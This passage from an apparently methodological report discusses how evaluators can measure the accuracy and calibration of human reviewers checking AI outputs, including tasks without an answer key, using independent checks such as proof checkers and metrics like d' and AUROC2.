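An evaluator can also measure doubt without asking for a number, by letting each reviewer choose ten of their 100 verdicts for a second check. If 15 of the verdicts are wrong, ten chosen at random would include an average of 1.5 wrong ones, so a reviewer whose ten include six has useful doubts. This method is less detailed than a full set of ratings, but many reviewers already decide which of their verdicts need a second check.

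### When nobody knows the right answer

Every entry in the table except the exclusions requires an answer key, which may not exist for the hardest tasks. Reviewers are also most likely to need help from AI on these tasks.

Evaluators can choose tasks that are hard for the reviewer but not for themselves. Recchia and colleagues, for example, asked lay people questions about law and medicine whose answers were already known. For tasks that are hard even for specialists, the evaluator can use an independent check that the reviewer doesn't see. A mathematician could review an AI's proof by reading it, and the evaluator could then compare the mathematician's judgment with a proof checker's result. Ding and colleagues rank such checks by how hard they are to fool, with formal proof checkers at the top, followed by tests that run code and then by physical experiments and simulators.

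The weakness of this approach is that tasks with a reliable check may be easier to review than tasks without one. An evaluator can look for signs of this by testing reviewers at several levels of difficulty. If d' and AUROC2 fall steadily as the tasks get harder, it would be unsafe to assume that they stop falling on tasks without an answer key.

Agreement can't replace a missing answer key. In Yorke's experiment, all eight versions of the GPT-4o setup gave the same label to 191 questions on which the human coders had chosen a different one. The coders may have been wrong about some of these, but eight matching labels from one model don't show that they were. Reviewers who have all read the same AI explanation could likewise agree because it persuaded them, whether or not it was correct. Where no independent check exists, the evaluator should report hits, d' and AUROC2 as unknown rather than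 substitute a rate of agreement.
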